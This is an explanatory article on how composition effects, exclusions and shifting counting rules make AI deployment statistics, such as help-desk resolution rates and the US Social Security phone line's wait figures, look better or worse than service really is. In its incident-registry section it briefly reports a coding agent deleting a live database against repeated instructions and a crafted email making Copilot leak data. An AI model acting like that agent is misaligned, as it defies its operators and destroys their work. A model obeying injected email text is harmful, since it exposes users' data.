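# Composition effects in AI deployment statistics: how averages improve while some people are served worse

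## How an average can improve while people are served worse

Organisations that use artificial intelligence on real cases, such as customer questions, medical scans or loan applications, usually publish their results as an aggregate figure, a single number that summarises every case counted. These organisations are called deployers, as distinct from the developers that build the systems, though one company can be both. An aggregate figure depends on how well the system does on each kind of case and on the mix, meaning each kind's share of the total. A composition effect is a change or difference in the figure that comes from the mix and not from results on any one kind of case.

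Demographers knew about this problem long before AI. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) describes Joel Cohen's 1986 comparison of death rates in Sweden and Costa Rica. Sweden's rate was 9.29 per thousand people and Costa Rica's was 8.12, although Swedes were less likely to die at every age. Costa Rica's rate was lower because half its people were under 20, and young people seldom die.

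The same effect can occur in the figures that AI deployers publish. Coverage, or the automation rate, is the share of all cases that the AI system handles itself. Tom Eggemeier, chief executive of the customer-service software company Zendesk, puts it at 80 to 90% of support contacts at the company's most advanced customers (Tutova, 2026, *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*). A success rate is the share of cases that end well. Vendors often combine the two by counting the cases that the AI "resolves" without staff. HubSpot, another software company, reached 70% of support conversations on that measure in early 2026, up from 20% a year before (CX Today, 2026, *HubSpot's Customer Agent Hits 70% Resolution Rate in 12 Months*).

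AI tools cut L'Oréal's case handling time by 64%, according to *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which gives the example of a discount code that used to take an adviser about 15 screens and ten minutes. With the same software, a firm whose customers mostly want discount codes would probably show a bigger average saving than one whose customers mostly report allergic reactions.

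An average can be accurate and still mislead someone who wants to know whether people now get better service. The mix of cases can shift towards easy ones, a large group's gain can outweigh a small group's loss, or the deployer can leave difficult cases out of the count.

### The arithmetic behind every rate

One identity covers all of this:

overall rate = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group × rate in the group)

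When each case belongs to exactly one group, the overall rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) derives this from the law of total probability, which combines the chances in separate situations into an overall chance. The overall rate therefore always lies between the lowest and highest group rates, and its position in that range depends on the shares.

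The identity also works for coverage and average handling time, but a percentage speed-up needs different weights. If the mix stays the same, the overall percentage saving is the average of the groups' percentage savings, weighted by each group's share of the old working hours rather than its share of cases. A few long, tedious jobs can therefore account for most of the reported saving.

### An invented help desk

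Take a help desk that receives 1,000 cases a month, some easy and some hard, and then brings in an AI system.

| | Cases before | Successes before | Cases after | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 540 (90%) | 900 | 792 (88%) |
| Hard | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 1,000 | 842 (84.2%) |

The identity gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% for the month before and 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 50% = 84.2% for the month after. The help desk can truthfully announce a gain of 6.2 percentage points, but customers with easy questions are now slightly less likely to get an answer, and customers with hard questions are much less likely to get one. If the mix had stayed at 60 to 40, the new rates would have produced an average of 72.8%. Statisticians call this calculation standardisation.

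No one can fairly praise or condemn the help desk without knowing where the 300 missing hard cases went, because the table is consistent with several quite different explanations.

The customers may have given up on the chat and left before the software opened a case. If the desk counted all 300 as failures, it would have 842 successes in 1,300 cases, or 64.8%. Or the system may have passed its low-confidence cases to human staff, whose results are counted separately. The 84.2% would then cover only the cases the AI kept. If the staff settled the other 300 at the old rate of 60%, the combined result would be 1,022 successes in 1,300, or 78.6%, about where the desk began.

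The same total can also occur when no hard cases go missing. Suppose 400 hard cases still arrive each month while easy ones grow from 600 to 3,600. The mix is again 90% easy and 10% hard, and the total is again 84.2%, but the number of hard cases that fail has risen from 160 to 200. Growth like this is plausible where AI makes it easy to ask. Eggemeier told Tutova that he had contacted companies about ten times in a week, more than in the whole past year.

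A critic's case is weakest if the desk changed its labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from American schools. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, a college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, but it fell within every band of school grades, for instance from 619 to 607 among pupils with an A+. Schools had begun to mark more generously, so the best pupils in each band moved up to the next, where they were weaker than the pupils already there. This lowered the average in every band without any pupil doing worse.

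The help desk could have produced the same figures by reclassifying 300 hard cases as easy. If the original 600 easy cases still succeed at 90%, the 300 reclassified cases must succeed at 84% to bring the enlarged easy group to 88%. The success rate for the original 400 hard cases would then have risen from 60% to 75.5%. In that case, the AI helped many people, and the success rates fell in both groups only because cases were reclassified. So a breakdown by group is not always more reliable than the total, because it depends on cases being classified the same way throughout.

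### Simpson reversals

The help desk is an example of a Simpson reversal, which is a comparison that goes one way in every subgroup and the other way in the total. Reversals can affect comparisons between two providers as well as between two months. Charpentier gives an invented example of two hospitals with 80 patients each. Hospital A loses 60% of its seriously ill patients and 20% of its healthier ones, while hospital B loses 70% and 30%. Hospital A does better with both kinds of patient but has the higher overall death rate, 50% against 40%, because 60 of its patients are seriously ill, compared with 20 of hospital B's. In the same way, a chart could show an AI system with a higher overall success rate than human staff even if the staff do better on both easy and hard cases, because the staff handle more of the hard ones.

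A reversal can happen only if the mix differs between the two sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states as a theorem that if both sides have the same subgroup shares, any direction common to all the subgroups also holds for the total. The rates must also overlap. At the help desk, the new rate for easy cases (88%) is higher than the old rate for hard cases (60%), so the total can rise as cases shift from hard to easy. If every new rate had been lower than every old one, no change of mix could have raised the total.

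Simpson's paradox is named after a short paper that Edward Simpson published in 1951, though Karl Pearson had pointed out the effect in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903. The best-known real data come from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell showed in 1975 that women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* tabulates the six largest departments, where men had the higher overall rate, 45% against 30%, but women had the higher rate in four of the six. Using the same departmental weights for both sexes, it gives rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Berkeley falls just short of a full reversal because men had the higher rate in the other two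 departments.

Sometimes the total is more reliable than the comparison within groups. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI assistance raises output, or at least never lowers it, at every level of worker skill. Over time, however, workers who rely on the assistance fall to lower skill levels, and if this effect is strong enough, the workforce produces less than it would have without AI. This is a Simpson reversal, though in a model and not in measured data. The total gives the right answer here because the AI itself causes the change in mix and every worker stays in the count. The comparison within skill levels misses the loss of skill, so it makes AI look better than it is. At the help desk whose customers gave up, the AI also caused the change in mix, but the people it affected dropped out of the total.

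### Dilution: a small group's loss in a large average

A group can also lose out unnoticed in a simpler case. Suppose 95% of customers belong to a majority and 5% to a minority, both before and after the AI is introduced. The majority's success rate rises from 90% to 94%, and the minority's falls from 70% to 40%. The overall success rate still rises, from 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 89.0% to 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 40% = 91.3%. Among 10,000 customers, 380 more people in the majority get what they came for and 150 fewer in the minority do.

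This is dilution, in which a small group's loss is hidden by an average that a large group dominates. When the groups make up 95% and 5% of customers, each point the majority gains offsets a 19-point loss in the minority. Here the majority gained four points, enough to offset a 76-point loss, but the minority's success rate was only 70% to begin with. The total would therefore have risen to 89.3% even if the system had failed every minority customer.

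Dilution differs from a Simpson reversal, in which the total moves in the opposite direction from every group. Here the mix stayed fixed and the total moved with the majority. Dilution is also much easier to produce. Simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in 2009, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, put the chance of a reversal in randomly generated tables at no more than about 3%. By comparison, suppose two groups have a fixed mix and their rates change independently, with gains and losses of any size equally likely. One group gains while the other loses in half of all comparisons, and the total rises in half of those, so about one comparison in four combines a better total with a group that is worse off. Neither estimate is a good guide to real deployments. The encyclopedia itself questions how far random tables resemble real data, and a deployer that steers hard cases away from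 its AI is not assigning them at random. Still, someone who checks only for reversals will miss dilution, the more ordinary problem.

Some research papers use "Simpson's paradox" broadly, which can obscure the difference between reversal and dilution. *De-paradox Tree* (2026), which proposes an algorithm for finding misleading totals, applies the term both to reversals that come from an unequal mix and to cases where some subgroups agree with the total and others oppose it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) also uses it broadly. The study tested whether alignment (further training to change a model's behaviour) aimed at bias on one attribute worsened language models' bias on others. The pooled analysis showed no such harm, but separating the test questions by context revealed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.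 If the term is limited to reversals caused by an unequal mix, this result resembles dilution more than reversal. The distinction matters in practice because standardisation corrects for a shift in the mix, but not for a group's losses when the mix stays the same.

How much an average can hide also depends on how people are grouped. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a model that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in medical images. The model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across groups defined by patients' recorded data, and from 0.10 to 0.98 across groups found by an algorithm. An average, or even a conventional breakdown, can therefore hide a group in which the model misses nine out of ten cases. These are gaps between groups at one point in time, so they do not show that the model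 made anyone's care worse.

### Leaving cases out of the count

A deployer can also raise a success rate by leaving cases out of the count, without any change in the work. In its last month before AI, the help desk had 780 successes in 1,000 cases. If it had excluded 300 of the hard cases, it would have reported 600 successes in 700 cases, or 85.7%. That is higher than the rate in the month with the AI, though every customer would have received the same answer as before. In the identity, exclusion reduces the share of the omitted cases to zero, while a true change of mix means that fewer such cases exist or more of the others do. Readers cannot tell the two apart from the published total alone.

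A statistic can leave people out without bad faith, sometimes because the product is not available to them. Airbnb's shareholder letter for the last quarter of 2025 reported that its AI assistant settled about a third of issues without an agent. At the time, the assistant served only English, French and Spanish speakers in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Airbnb planned to extend it worldwide during 2026, so later percentages may average over a different set of people. In its first-quarter results, Airbnb (2026) gave the rate as over 40%, but only for guests who contact support through the assistant.

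Such limits are often lost when a figure is repeated. Customer Experience Dive correctly reported that Airbnb's assistant resolved nearly 45% of the inquiries that began with it in the second quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) described the same result as 45% of user inquiries. *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026), a Dow Jones item published by Morningstar, cites Raymond James analysts who put the share of all support issues at 33% in that quarter and about 40% in the next. If both counts define a resolved issue the same way, roughly one in four issues in the second quarter never started with the assistant.

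The confusion can also hurt the deployer. Anyone who compares August's 45% with November's 40% will think the assistant got worse, although it improved by seven points when both months are counted the same way.

Incentives can increase exclusion. Charpentier observes that a hospital that wants to climb a ranking can admit less seriously ill patients and avoid complex cases, which will improve its indicators but not its care. A company that sells AI by its resolution rate has a similar reason to quote results from its best clients. Eggemeier's figure of 80 to 90% applies to Zendesk's most advanced customers, but the headline of his interview leaves this out.

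### Hard cases and vulnerable people

The help desk example divided cases by difficulty, while the dilution example divided people into a majority and a minority. The hardest cases are those that any handler, human or machine, is least likely to settle correctly, because the facts are complicated, the rules conflict or the request is rare. Vulnerable people are those who are harmed most by a failure or have the fewest ways around it, such as someone who has no money to cover a delayed refund or who cannot use the telephone when the chat fails.

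Disadvantaged people often have harder cases, because illness, poverty and migration produce complicated files. With AI, the difficulty of a case also depends on the system's training. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of how developers and outsiders test AI systems, attributes systematically unequal results across groups to sparse data, skewed datasets and modelling decisions, and says that scarce resources for some languages make the disparities worse. A request to change a delivery address is trivial for any clerk who shares the customer's language, but it can be hard for an AI system if it is written in a language with little training text. The person who wrote it may also be among those least able to complain in English.

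But the overlap between hard cases and vulnerable customers is only partial. A multinational's tax query may be as hard as any the desk receives, but the multinational has lawyers. A blind customer who wants to reset a password has one of the easiest cases. If the chat window does not work with her screen reader, a deployer that breaks down its results only by difficulty will count her as one of 108 failures among the easy cases, 88% of which succeed.

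## Establish what the figure counts and whom it leaves out

The blind customer who could not reset her password at least appears in the help desk's count, as a failure. People who hang up, or who only ever hear a busy signal, often appear nowhere. So the first check on a published figure is to establish what it counts. It takes five questions:

1. What is one case: a person, a call, a conversation or a single answer?
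2. What counts as success?
3. Who decides whether a case succeeded?
4. Which cases did the deployer drop?
5. Who had a way to report that the service failed them?

The order matters, because nobody can tell which cases are missing before knowing what a case is.

### The Social Security telephone line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits to about 74 million people, many of whom call its national 800 number. The agency moved the line to a new platform in August 2024 and added an AI voice bot in April 2025. After a dispute about waiting times, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, to check the numbers. Its report, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), covers fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), when the line received 93.5 million calls.

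| What happened to the call | Calls (millions) | Average time | How it enters the "average speed of answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 34.7 | 2.6 minutes in the system (May to September) | Left out |
| An employee called back | 23.8 | 108.6 minutes until the callback | As zero, if the caller took the first offer |
| An employee answered a caller on hold | 9.3 | About 59 minutes on hold | As the real wait |
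| Abandoned in the queue | 21.3 | 22 to 38 minutes before giving up, depending on the month | Left out |
| Busy signal | About 3 | None | Left out |

The rows of the table add up to about 92 million, which leaves room for roughly 1.4 million callers who hung up inside the automated menu. But the inspector general's office also counts 3.8 million such callers between May and September alone, and it does not explain the difference.

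The agency says it served 68 million "callers" on this line, but it counts calls, so someone who rings five times is counted five times. Until April 2025 it counted each automated response as a separate call, so a person who asked about a replacement card and then about the nearest office in one call was counted twice. The auditors vouch for the automation counts from May onwards, but the 34.7 million covers the whole year, so it may be somewhat too high.

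The agency counts a caller as served if an employee spoke to them or the automated system handled the call without passing it on. By that measure, it served about 27 million more callers than in fiscal 2024, an increase of 65%. Calls handled by automation rose by about 31 million over the year, from about 300,000 a month in 2024 to almost 2.9 million a month in 2025. If both years' totals count the same things, employees spoke to about 4 million fewer callers, a drop of roughly 12%, and automation accounted for all of the growth. This is an estimate because the auditors did not check the 2024 figures, which came from the old platform.

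For automated calls, the phone system determines who counts as served. A caller who hears a standard answer and never reaches an employee is counted, whether or not the answer helped. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* quotes Kristen Dama, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, who says the bot disconnects some clients once it has classed their question as answered. AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, also made about 25 test calls. On some, the bot could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, or confused retirement benefits with a separate programme for people on low incomes. AARP describes its test as unscientific, and Dama says the bot has improved dramatically since its launch.

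### Rebuilding the average wait

The agency's main published measure is the average speed of answer, which it defines as the time callers actively wait on hold before they speak to an employee. When the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers a callback. A caller who accepts the first offer is counted in the average as having waited zero minutes.

With that rule, anyone can recalculate the published figure from the table. The 59-minute hold time comes from the audit, as reported in Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*.

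(9.3 million × 59 minutes + 23.8 million × 0 minutes) ÷ 33.1 million = about 16.6 minutes

The auditors give 15 minutes for the year and Nextgov gives 15.9. The small gap that remains probably comes from rounding and from the way the months were averaged. If the callbacks go in at their real length, the result is very different:

(9.3 million × 59 minutes + 23.8 million × 108.6 minutes) ÷ 33.1 million = about 95 minutes

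So people who got through to an employee waited an hour and a half on average, about six times the published figure.

An hour spent waiting for a callback is less of a burden than an hour on hold, because the caller can cook dinner or go to work. This is a reason not to add the two waits together. But waiting for a callback is still a burden, especially for someone who has borrowed a phone, and the agency gives callers no estimate of when it will call. It also cancels any callbacks it has not made by the end of the day. A fairer publication would report the two waits separately, with the number of people who had each kind of wait.

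Because callbacks count as zero, the average also depends on how many people choose them. About 72% of the callers who reached an employee did so through a callback. If that share rose to 85% and the hold time stayed at 59 minutes, the published average would fall from 16.6 minutes to 8.9 without anyone reaching an employee sooner.

During fiscal 2025, by contrast, the published average understated how much the wait on hold had improved, although it still made every month's wait look far shorter than it was. Between October 2024 and September 2025 the published average fell 45%, from 12.7 to 7.0 minutes, while the average hold fell 63%, from about 51 minutes to 19. Dividing the published average by the average hold for each month suggests that the share of answered callers who waited on hold grew from about a quarter to more than a third, probably because shorter queues produce fewer callback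 offers.

Senator Warren also asked for the median time to reach an employee, but the agency had none. People often recommend a median because a few very long waits don't raise it much. Under the agency's definition it would have been useless, because so many callers are counted as waiting zero minutes that the median would almost certainly have been zero.

### The calls outside the average

**Which cases did the deployer drop?** The average speed of answer covers only callers who reached an employee. The 21.3 million abandoned calls include those from people who hung up on hold, people who missed three callback attempts, and people whose callbacks the agency cancelled at the end of the day. If all the abandoned calls and busy signals came from people who wanted an employee, callers reached one in 33 million of about 57 million attempts, or 58%.

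That is a percentage of calls. Many callers who gave up on Monday presumably got through on Tuesday, so the share of people who never reached anyone must be smaller, though we cannot tell how much smaller from call counts.

The audit also leaves out calls made directly to local field offices. In July 2025 the agency began to put about 1,000 field office employees on the national line each day. On those days they do none of their usual work, such as serving visitors in the lobby. The national line's average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, but its figures would not show any longer waits at the field offices. The agency's managers told the auditors that they were monitoring the field offices and had found no major problems so far, but the auditors did not test this.

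In the agency's post-call survey, 87% of those who answered the question said the agency had settled their issue on the first contact. Only callers who spoke to an employee can take the survey. That excludes everyone whom automation handled and everyone who gave up, so about 65% of the year's calls could not produce a response. People who used only the automated service can comment through a form on the agency's website that covers all its services, but those who called because they couldn't use the website are unlikely to do so.

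None of the measures listed in the audit separates callers by age or disability, although the people who use the line are often old or disabled. The agency published no results for these groups, so its figures cannot show whether the automated service works as well for a deaf caller or an 85-year-old as for other callers.

The published measures also kept changing, and the agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners in twelve months. In March 2025 its website carried 13 new year-to-date telephone figures, including average hold time and average wait for a callback. In April it kept three of the 13 and added live waiting times. By July it showed only the average speed of answer, the calls handled by automation, the total served and a breakdown of how quickly calls were answered. The commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told members of Congress that he had overseen a redesign to give more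 prominence to automated calls and less to waits. According to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, he called the waiting times "discouraging" and suggested that they might put people off calling. The worry has some basis, since a two-hour figure could deter someone with an urgent problem, but the redesign also removed numbers that readers need to interpret the average speed of answer.

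The agency has since restored some measures. Hold and callback wait times were still missing in early 2026, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. Its publisher, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, is a left-leaning think tank that has opposed the agency's staff cuts.

### The agency's defence

The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from the platform's data and found them accurate. They also concluded that service had improved over the year, and the evidence above supports this, since holds, callbacks and the published average were all shorter in September than they had been in October. The auditors stated the zero-wait rule in the summary at the front of their findings.

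"Accurate" here means that the agency applied its own formula correctly. The Social Security Administration's press release *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) says the agency cut "the average wait time" from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September. Both numbers are the average speed of answer, which counts even a two-hour wait for a callback as zero, and few people would guess that from the phrase "average wait time." January was also the worst month of the year. Compared with September 2024, when the figure was 12 minutes, the fall is about 42% instead of 77%.

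It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from AI. The auditors credit both the new platform, with its larger capacity and automated options, and the reassigned staff. Extra staff cannot explain the improvement between January and June, when the published average more than halved while the number of employees on the line fell by about 10%. But the number of callers served also fell, from 7.1 million in January to 4.9 million in June, which would be expected to shorten queues. The agency attributes the earlier surge to a new law affecting 3.2 million beneficiaries. From July, the extra staff are the obvious explanation.

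### What disability advocates can add

Interviews can provide some of the information missing from the published figures. Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 lawyers and benefits specialists at 32 organisations between July and September 2025 for *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, published in March 2026. The organisations represent more than 8,000 people who claim disability benefits.

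Advocates described an AI phone menu that worked badly for callers with speech or hearing disabilities. One said a client had to come to the office for help because the bot could not understand his speech. Several advocates had learned to repeat a key word until the system connected them to a person. Others said that calls now reached an employee quickly but at the wrong office, where "They just can't help you," as one put it. Such a call improves the average answering time even though the caller gets no help.

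The interviews are good evidence that such failures happen and of how they happen, and advocates in several parts of the country reported the same ones. But the interviews don't show how often the failures happen. The researchers recruited mostly through advocates' mailing lists, and people with a grievance may be more likely to reply. Eighteen of the 32 interviews came from two of the agency's ten former regions, centred on Chicago and Philadelphia. Advocates also tend to meet claimants whose cases have gone wrong, and seldom people who got what they needed, such as a Medicare card, in one call. Most of the advocates prefer to ring field offices, whose lines the audit did not cover.

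Savin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how claimants without a representative fare, but they suspect that those people do worse. That is plausible, since an advocate learns the key word and passes it on. The agency's results broken down by disability would show how common the problem is, and the interviews are a good reason to ask for them.

### When silence counts as success

Software companies call a conversation "contained" if the AI system dealt with it and no human did, which is what "handled by automation" means for the Social Security line. Vendors disagree about when a conversation counts as "resolved", a term that suggests the problem was solved. Zendesk says in its marketing that the definition "varies wildly" across the market.

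Intercom, one of its competitors, sells an AI agent called Fin for $0.99 per successful outcome. Under Fin's pricing rules, a resolution is confirmed if the customer writes something like "that helped", and assumed if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer and asks for nothing more within 24 hours. Intercom acknowledges that a frustrated customer who just leaves counts as a billable resolution, unless the software detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person.

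Intercom stops counting a conversation as resolved if the customer returns to it, and does not count silence after a clarifying question as a resolution, but gaps remain. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, an August 2026 thread on Intercom's user forum, a user asked whether anyone follows up on customers who give up on the chat and then, for example, telephone. *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Sher's fuller version of Intercom's rules, says a conversation can still count as resolved if a customer asks for a person, the system first requests some details and the customer goes quiet.

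Other companies draw the line in different places:

- Microsoft's *Measuring copilot outcomes* treats a session as resolved if the user confirms success or simply lets it time out. Its newer dashboard, described in Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, at least shows the confirmed and implied resolutions separately.
- Zendesk has counted a resolution after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation found the bot's reply relevant. A page about refund policy is relevant to a missing refund, but it does not pay it.
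- Google Cloud puts sessions that neither reached a human nor came to a proper end in a category called "Other".

The figure depends heavily on the counting rule. For example, in a hypothetical month with 1,000 conversations, 200 customers confirm that the AI helped, 300 stop replying after an answer, 100 leave before getting one, and 400 go to human staff.

| Rule | Calculation | Reported rate |
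|---|---|---|
| Only confirmed successes count | 200 ÷ 1,000 | 20% |
| Silence after an answer also counts | 500 ÷ 1,000 | 50% |
| As above, leaving out people who got no answer | 500 ÷ 900 | 56% |
| Everyone who never reached staff counts | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |

The customers had the same experience in all four rows. The strictest rule can miss successes, because many satisfied people close a chat window without saying thank you. The deployer can estimate the true rate by contacting a random sample of the 300 silent customers. If half of the 300 had solved their problem, the true rate would be 35%. Without such a sample, the deployer knows only that the rate is between 20% and 50%, assuming that nobody who left without an answer or went to staff counts as an AI success.

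A deployer's rate can also jump because the vendor has changed the formula. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) split successful outcomes into two grades from May 18. A verified resolution has extra signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory, while a contained one only needs the AI to have handled a meaningful request with no human involvement or follow-up. Zendesk used to count only verified resolutions in its automated resolution rate and now counts both. A company with 350 verified and 150 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations would see its rate rise from 35% to 50% with no change in service. Zendesk warned customers to expect a rise and still bills only for verified resolutions. It is also recalculating up to two years of past data so that comparisons inside its dashboard stay fair, but the new rates can't be fairly compared with those in last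 year's press release. The chief executive's 80 to 90% is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

Intercom changed the denominator of Fin's resolution rate. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives the example of a company with 1,000 conversations, of which Fin was active in 750 and resolved 250. In another 250 of the 750, Fin never had a chance to answer, for instance because the company had told it to pass certain topics to staff. Intercom used to divide the 250 resolutions by 750, which gave 33%. From July 2026 it divides them by the 500 conversations in which Fin had an opportunity to answer, which gives 50%.

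The new rate is a reasonable measure of how well the AI does when it tries to help. But the cases dropped from the denominator include customers who asked for a person before asking anything else, and some of them may have done so because they expected the bot to fail. The automation rate, 250 out of all 1,000 conversations, stayed at 25% throughout. It is the safer figure to ask for because its denominator covers every conversation, though its numerator still includes the silent customers.

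### The same mistake against AI

Critics can misread a count as easily as deployers can. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools or with authority that someone has given them. In one, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but no customer is known to have been harmed. The registry records actual harm to a real party in 184 of the 487 events, or 38%.

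The registry counts only disclosed events, so the 38% figure doesn't mean that AI agents cause harm 38% of the time. The registry leaves out the millions of occasions on which an agent did its job, as well as harms that nobody reported, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Even as a description of the events, the 38% is unstable. It falls to 24%, or 81 of 336, in the researchers' primary population, which includes only generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted. That excludes, among others, 44 records of autonomous machines without generative AI, 43 of which involved harm. Leaving out the records from a single security research site raises the primary figure from 24% to 31%. The share also depends heavily on how events come to light. Harm occurred in 179 of 202 attacks seen in the field and failures that no attacker provoked, but in only 5 of 285 vulnerability reports and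 research demonstrations. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations next year, the overall share would drop from 38% to about 27% without any agent becoming safer.

The mix of disclosure routes also distorts the comparison by autonomy. In the primary population, harm occurred in 54% of the events involving fully autonomous systems and 8% of those involving assistants, but the fully autonomous group contains far more field attacks and spontaneous failures. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that every group had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 45% for fully autonomous systems and 42% for assistants. They warn against reading any of their figures as a failure rate. They also disclose a conflict of interest, since they work for a company that sells security products for AI agents.

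Error rates for health insurers' algorithms can have the same flaw when critics compute them only from denials that patients appealed. Suppose an algorithm leads to 10,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them and reviewers overturn 90. The error rate among appealed denials is 90%, but the appeals show only that at least 90 of the 10,000 denials were wrong. The rate across all denials would be 99.9% if every patient who did not appeal had a valid claim, and 0.9% if none of them did.

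The denials that people appeal may not resemble the rest. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make 90% too high as an estimate of the error rate. People who are very ill or have nobody to help them may let a wrongful denial stand, so many errors may never be reviewed. Reviewers may also overturn a denial because the patient sent in new documents, in which case the algorithm may have been right on the file it had. Appeals are better evidence when more people file them, but most denials probably go unchallenged even in the US disability programme, where CBPP puts the share of initially denied applicants who appeal at more than one-third. An insurer could estimate its algorithm's error rate by having independent clinicians review a random sample of all its denials, including uncontested ones.

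## Separate a change in the mix of cases from a change in performance

Once it is clear what a figure counts, the next step is to find out why it changed. The invented help desk's overall success rate rose from 78% to 84.2%, although the rate fell for both easy and hard cases. Two calculations can isolate the part of a change that comes from the mix of cases, using only each group's share of cases and its success rate before and after.

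### Standardisation

Standardisation, the calculation that gave the help desk's 72.8%, holds the mix fixed:

standardised rate = sum over groups of (fixed share × the group's rate)

At the old mix of 60% easy and 40% hard cases, the new rates of 88% on easy cases and 50% on hard ones would average 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.8%, which is 5.2 points below the old 78%.

The comparison can also hold the new mix fixed. With 90% easy cases and 10% hard ones, the old rates would have produced 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. The desk achieved 84.2%, so on this basis it lost 2.8 points. The first result applies to the customers the desk used to have, and the second to those it has now. The old mix gives hard cases four times as much weight, so it suits a reader concerned about customers with hard cases. A deployer that publishes a standardised series should choose the mix before seeing the results and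 keep it.

Standardising makes the estimate less precise. The new 50% rate for hard cases comes from only 100 cases, yet the old mix gives it 40% of the weight. If the two months are samples from a longer run, the 95% interval for the 5.2-point fall runs from about 0.4 to 10 points. The calculation also assumes that the AI would have settled half of the 300 hard cases that disappeared. If those were the hardest of the hard cases, 72.8% is too high.

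### The Kitagawa decomposition

Standardisation gives a corrected rate. A related calculation, which the American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955, splits the change itself into two parts that add up exactly:

change in the overall rate = sum of (change in share × average of the old and new rates) + sum of (average of the old and new shares × change in rate)

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of performance.

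| | Share of cases | Success rate | Mix effect (points) | Performance effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% → 90% | 90% → 88% | +0.30 × 89 = +26.7 | 0.75 × −2 = −1.5 |
| Hard | 40% → 10% | 60% → 50% | −0.30 × 55 = −16.5 | 0.25 × −10 = −2.5 |
| Total | | | +10.2 | −4.0 |

The help desk's gain of 6.2 points is therefore +10.2 from the mix and −4.0 from performance. The −4.0 is also the average of the two standardised results, −5.2 and −2.8. The performance column can be read row by row, and hard cases caused most of the loss. Only the total of the mix column can be interpreted, because one group's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

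Some analysts prefer to split the change into three parts. With the old month as the baseline, the mix contributes +9.0, performance −5.2, and an interaction term +2.4. The interaction is positive because the group that shrank also had the largest fall in results. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses this method to split changes in exposure to AI into reallocation, redesign and interaction. It is more explicit, but few readers of a press release will know how to interpret an interaction term.

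At the help desk, the performance effect is negative whatever weights are used, because both groups did worse. When the groups move in opposite directions, the sign can depend on the weights. Suppose the easy rate had risen from 90% to 94% while the hard rate fell from 60% to 50%. The performance effect would be −1.6 points at the old mix, +2.6 at the new mix and +0.5 in Kitagawa's version. A deployer could publish only the +2.6 and its arithmetic would be correct.

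With many variables, most groups contain too few cases for this arithmetic, so economists use a regression version named after Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca, who each published it in 1973. It involves the same choice of reference weights. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists five published options, and *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) is about how the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. The safest practice is to publish both sets of weights, or the group rates.

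### Autopilot and the freeway

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. From 2018, the company published quarterly figures for the distance between crashes, separately for Autopilot and for manual driving with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Cars on Autopilot went 1.46 to 2.35 times as far between crashes, an average of 43% fewer crashes per mile.

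Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla did not break its crash rates down by road type, so Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, used data from two other studies. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of manual miles. In the other study, which recorded about 3,500 volunteers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014, drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway as on it, and 28% of their miles were on freeways. Goodall adjusted both of Tesla's crash rates, with and without Autopilot, to that 28% freeway share.

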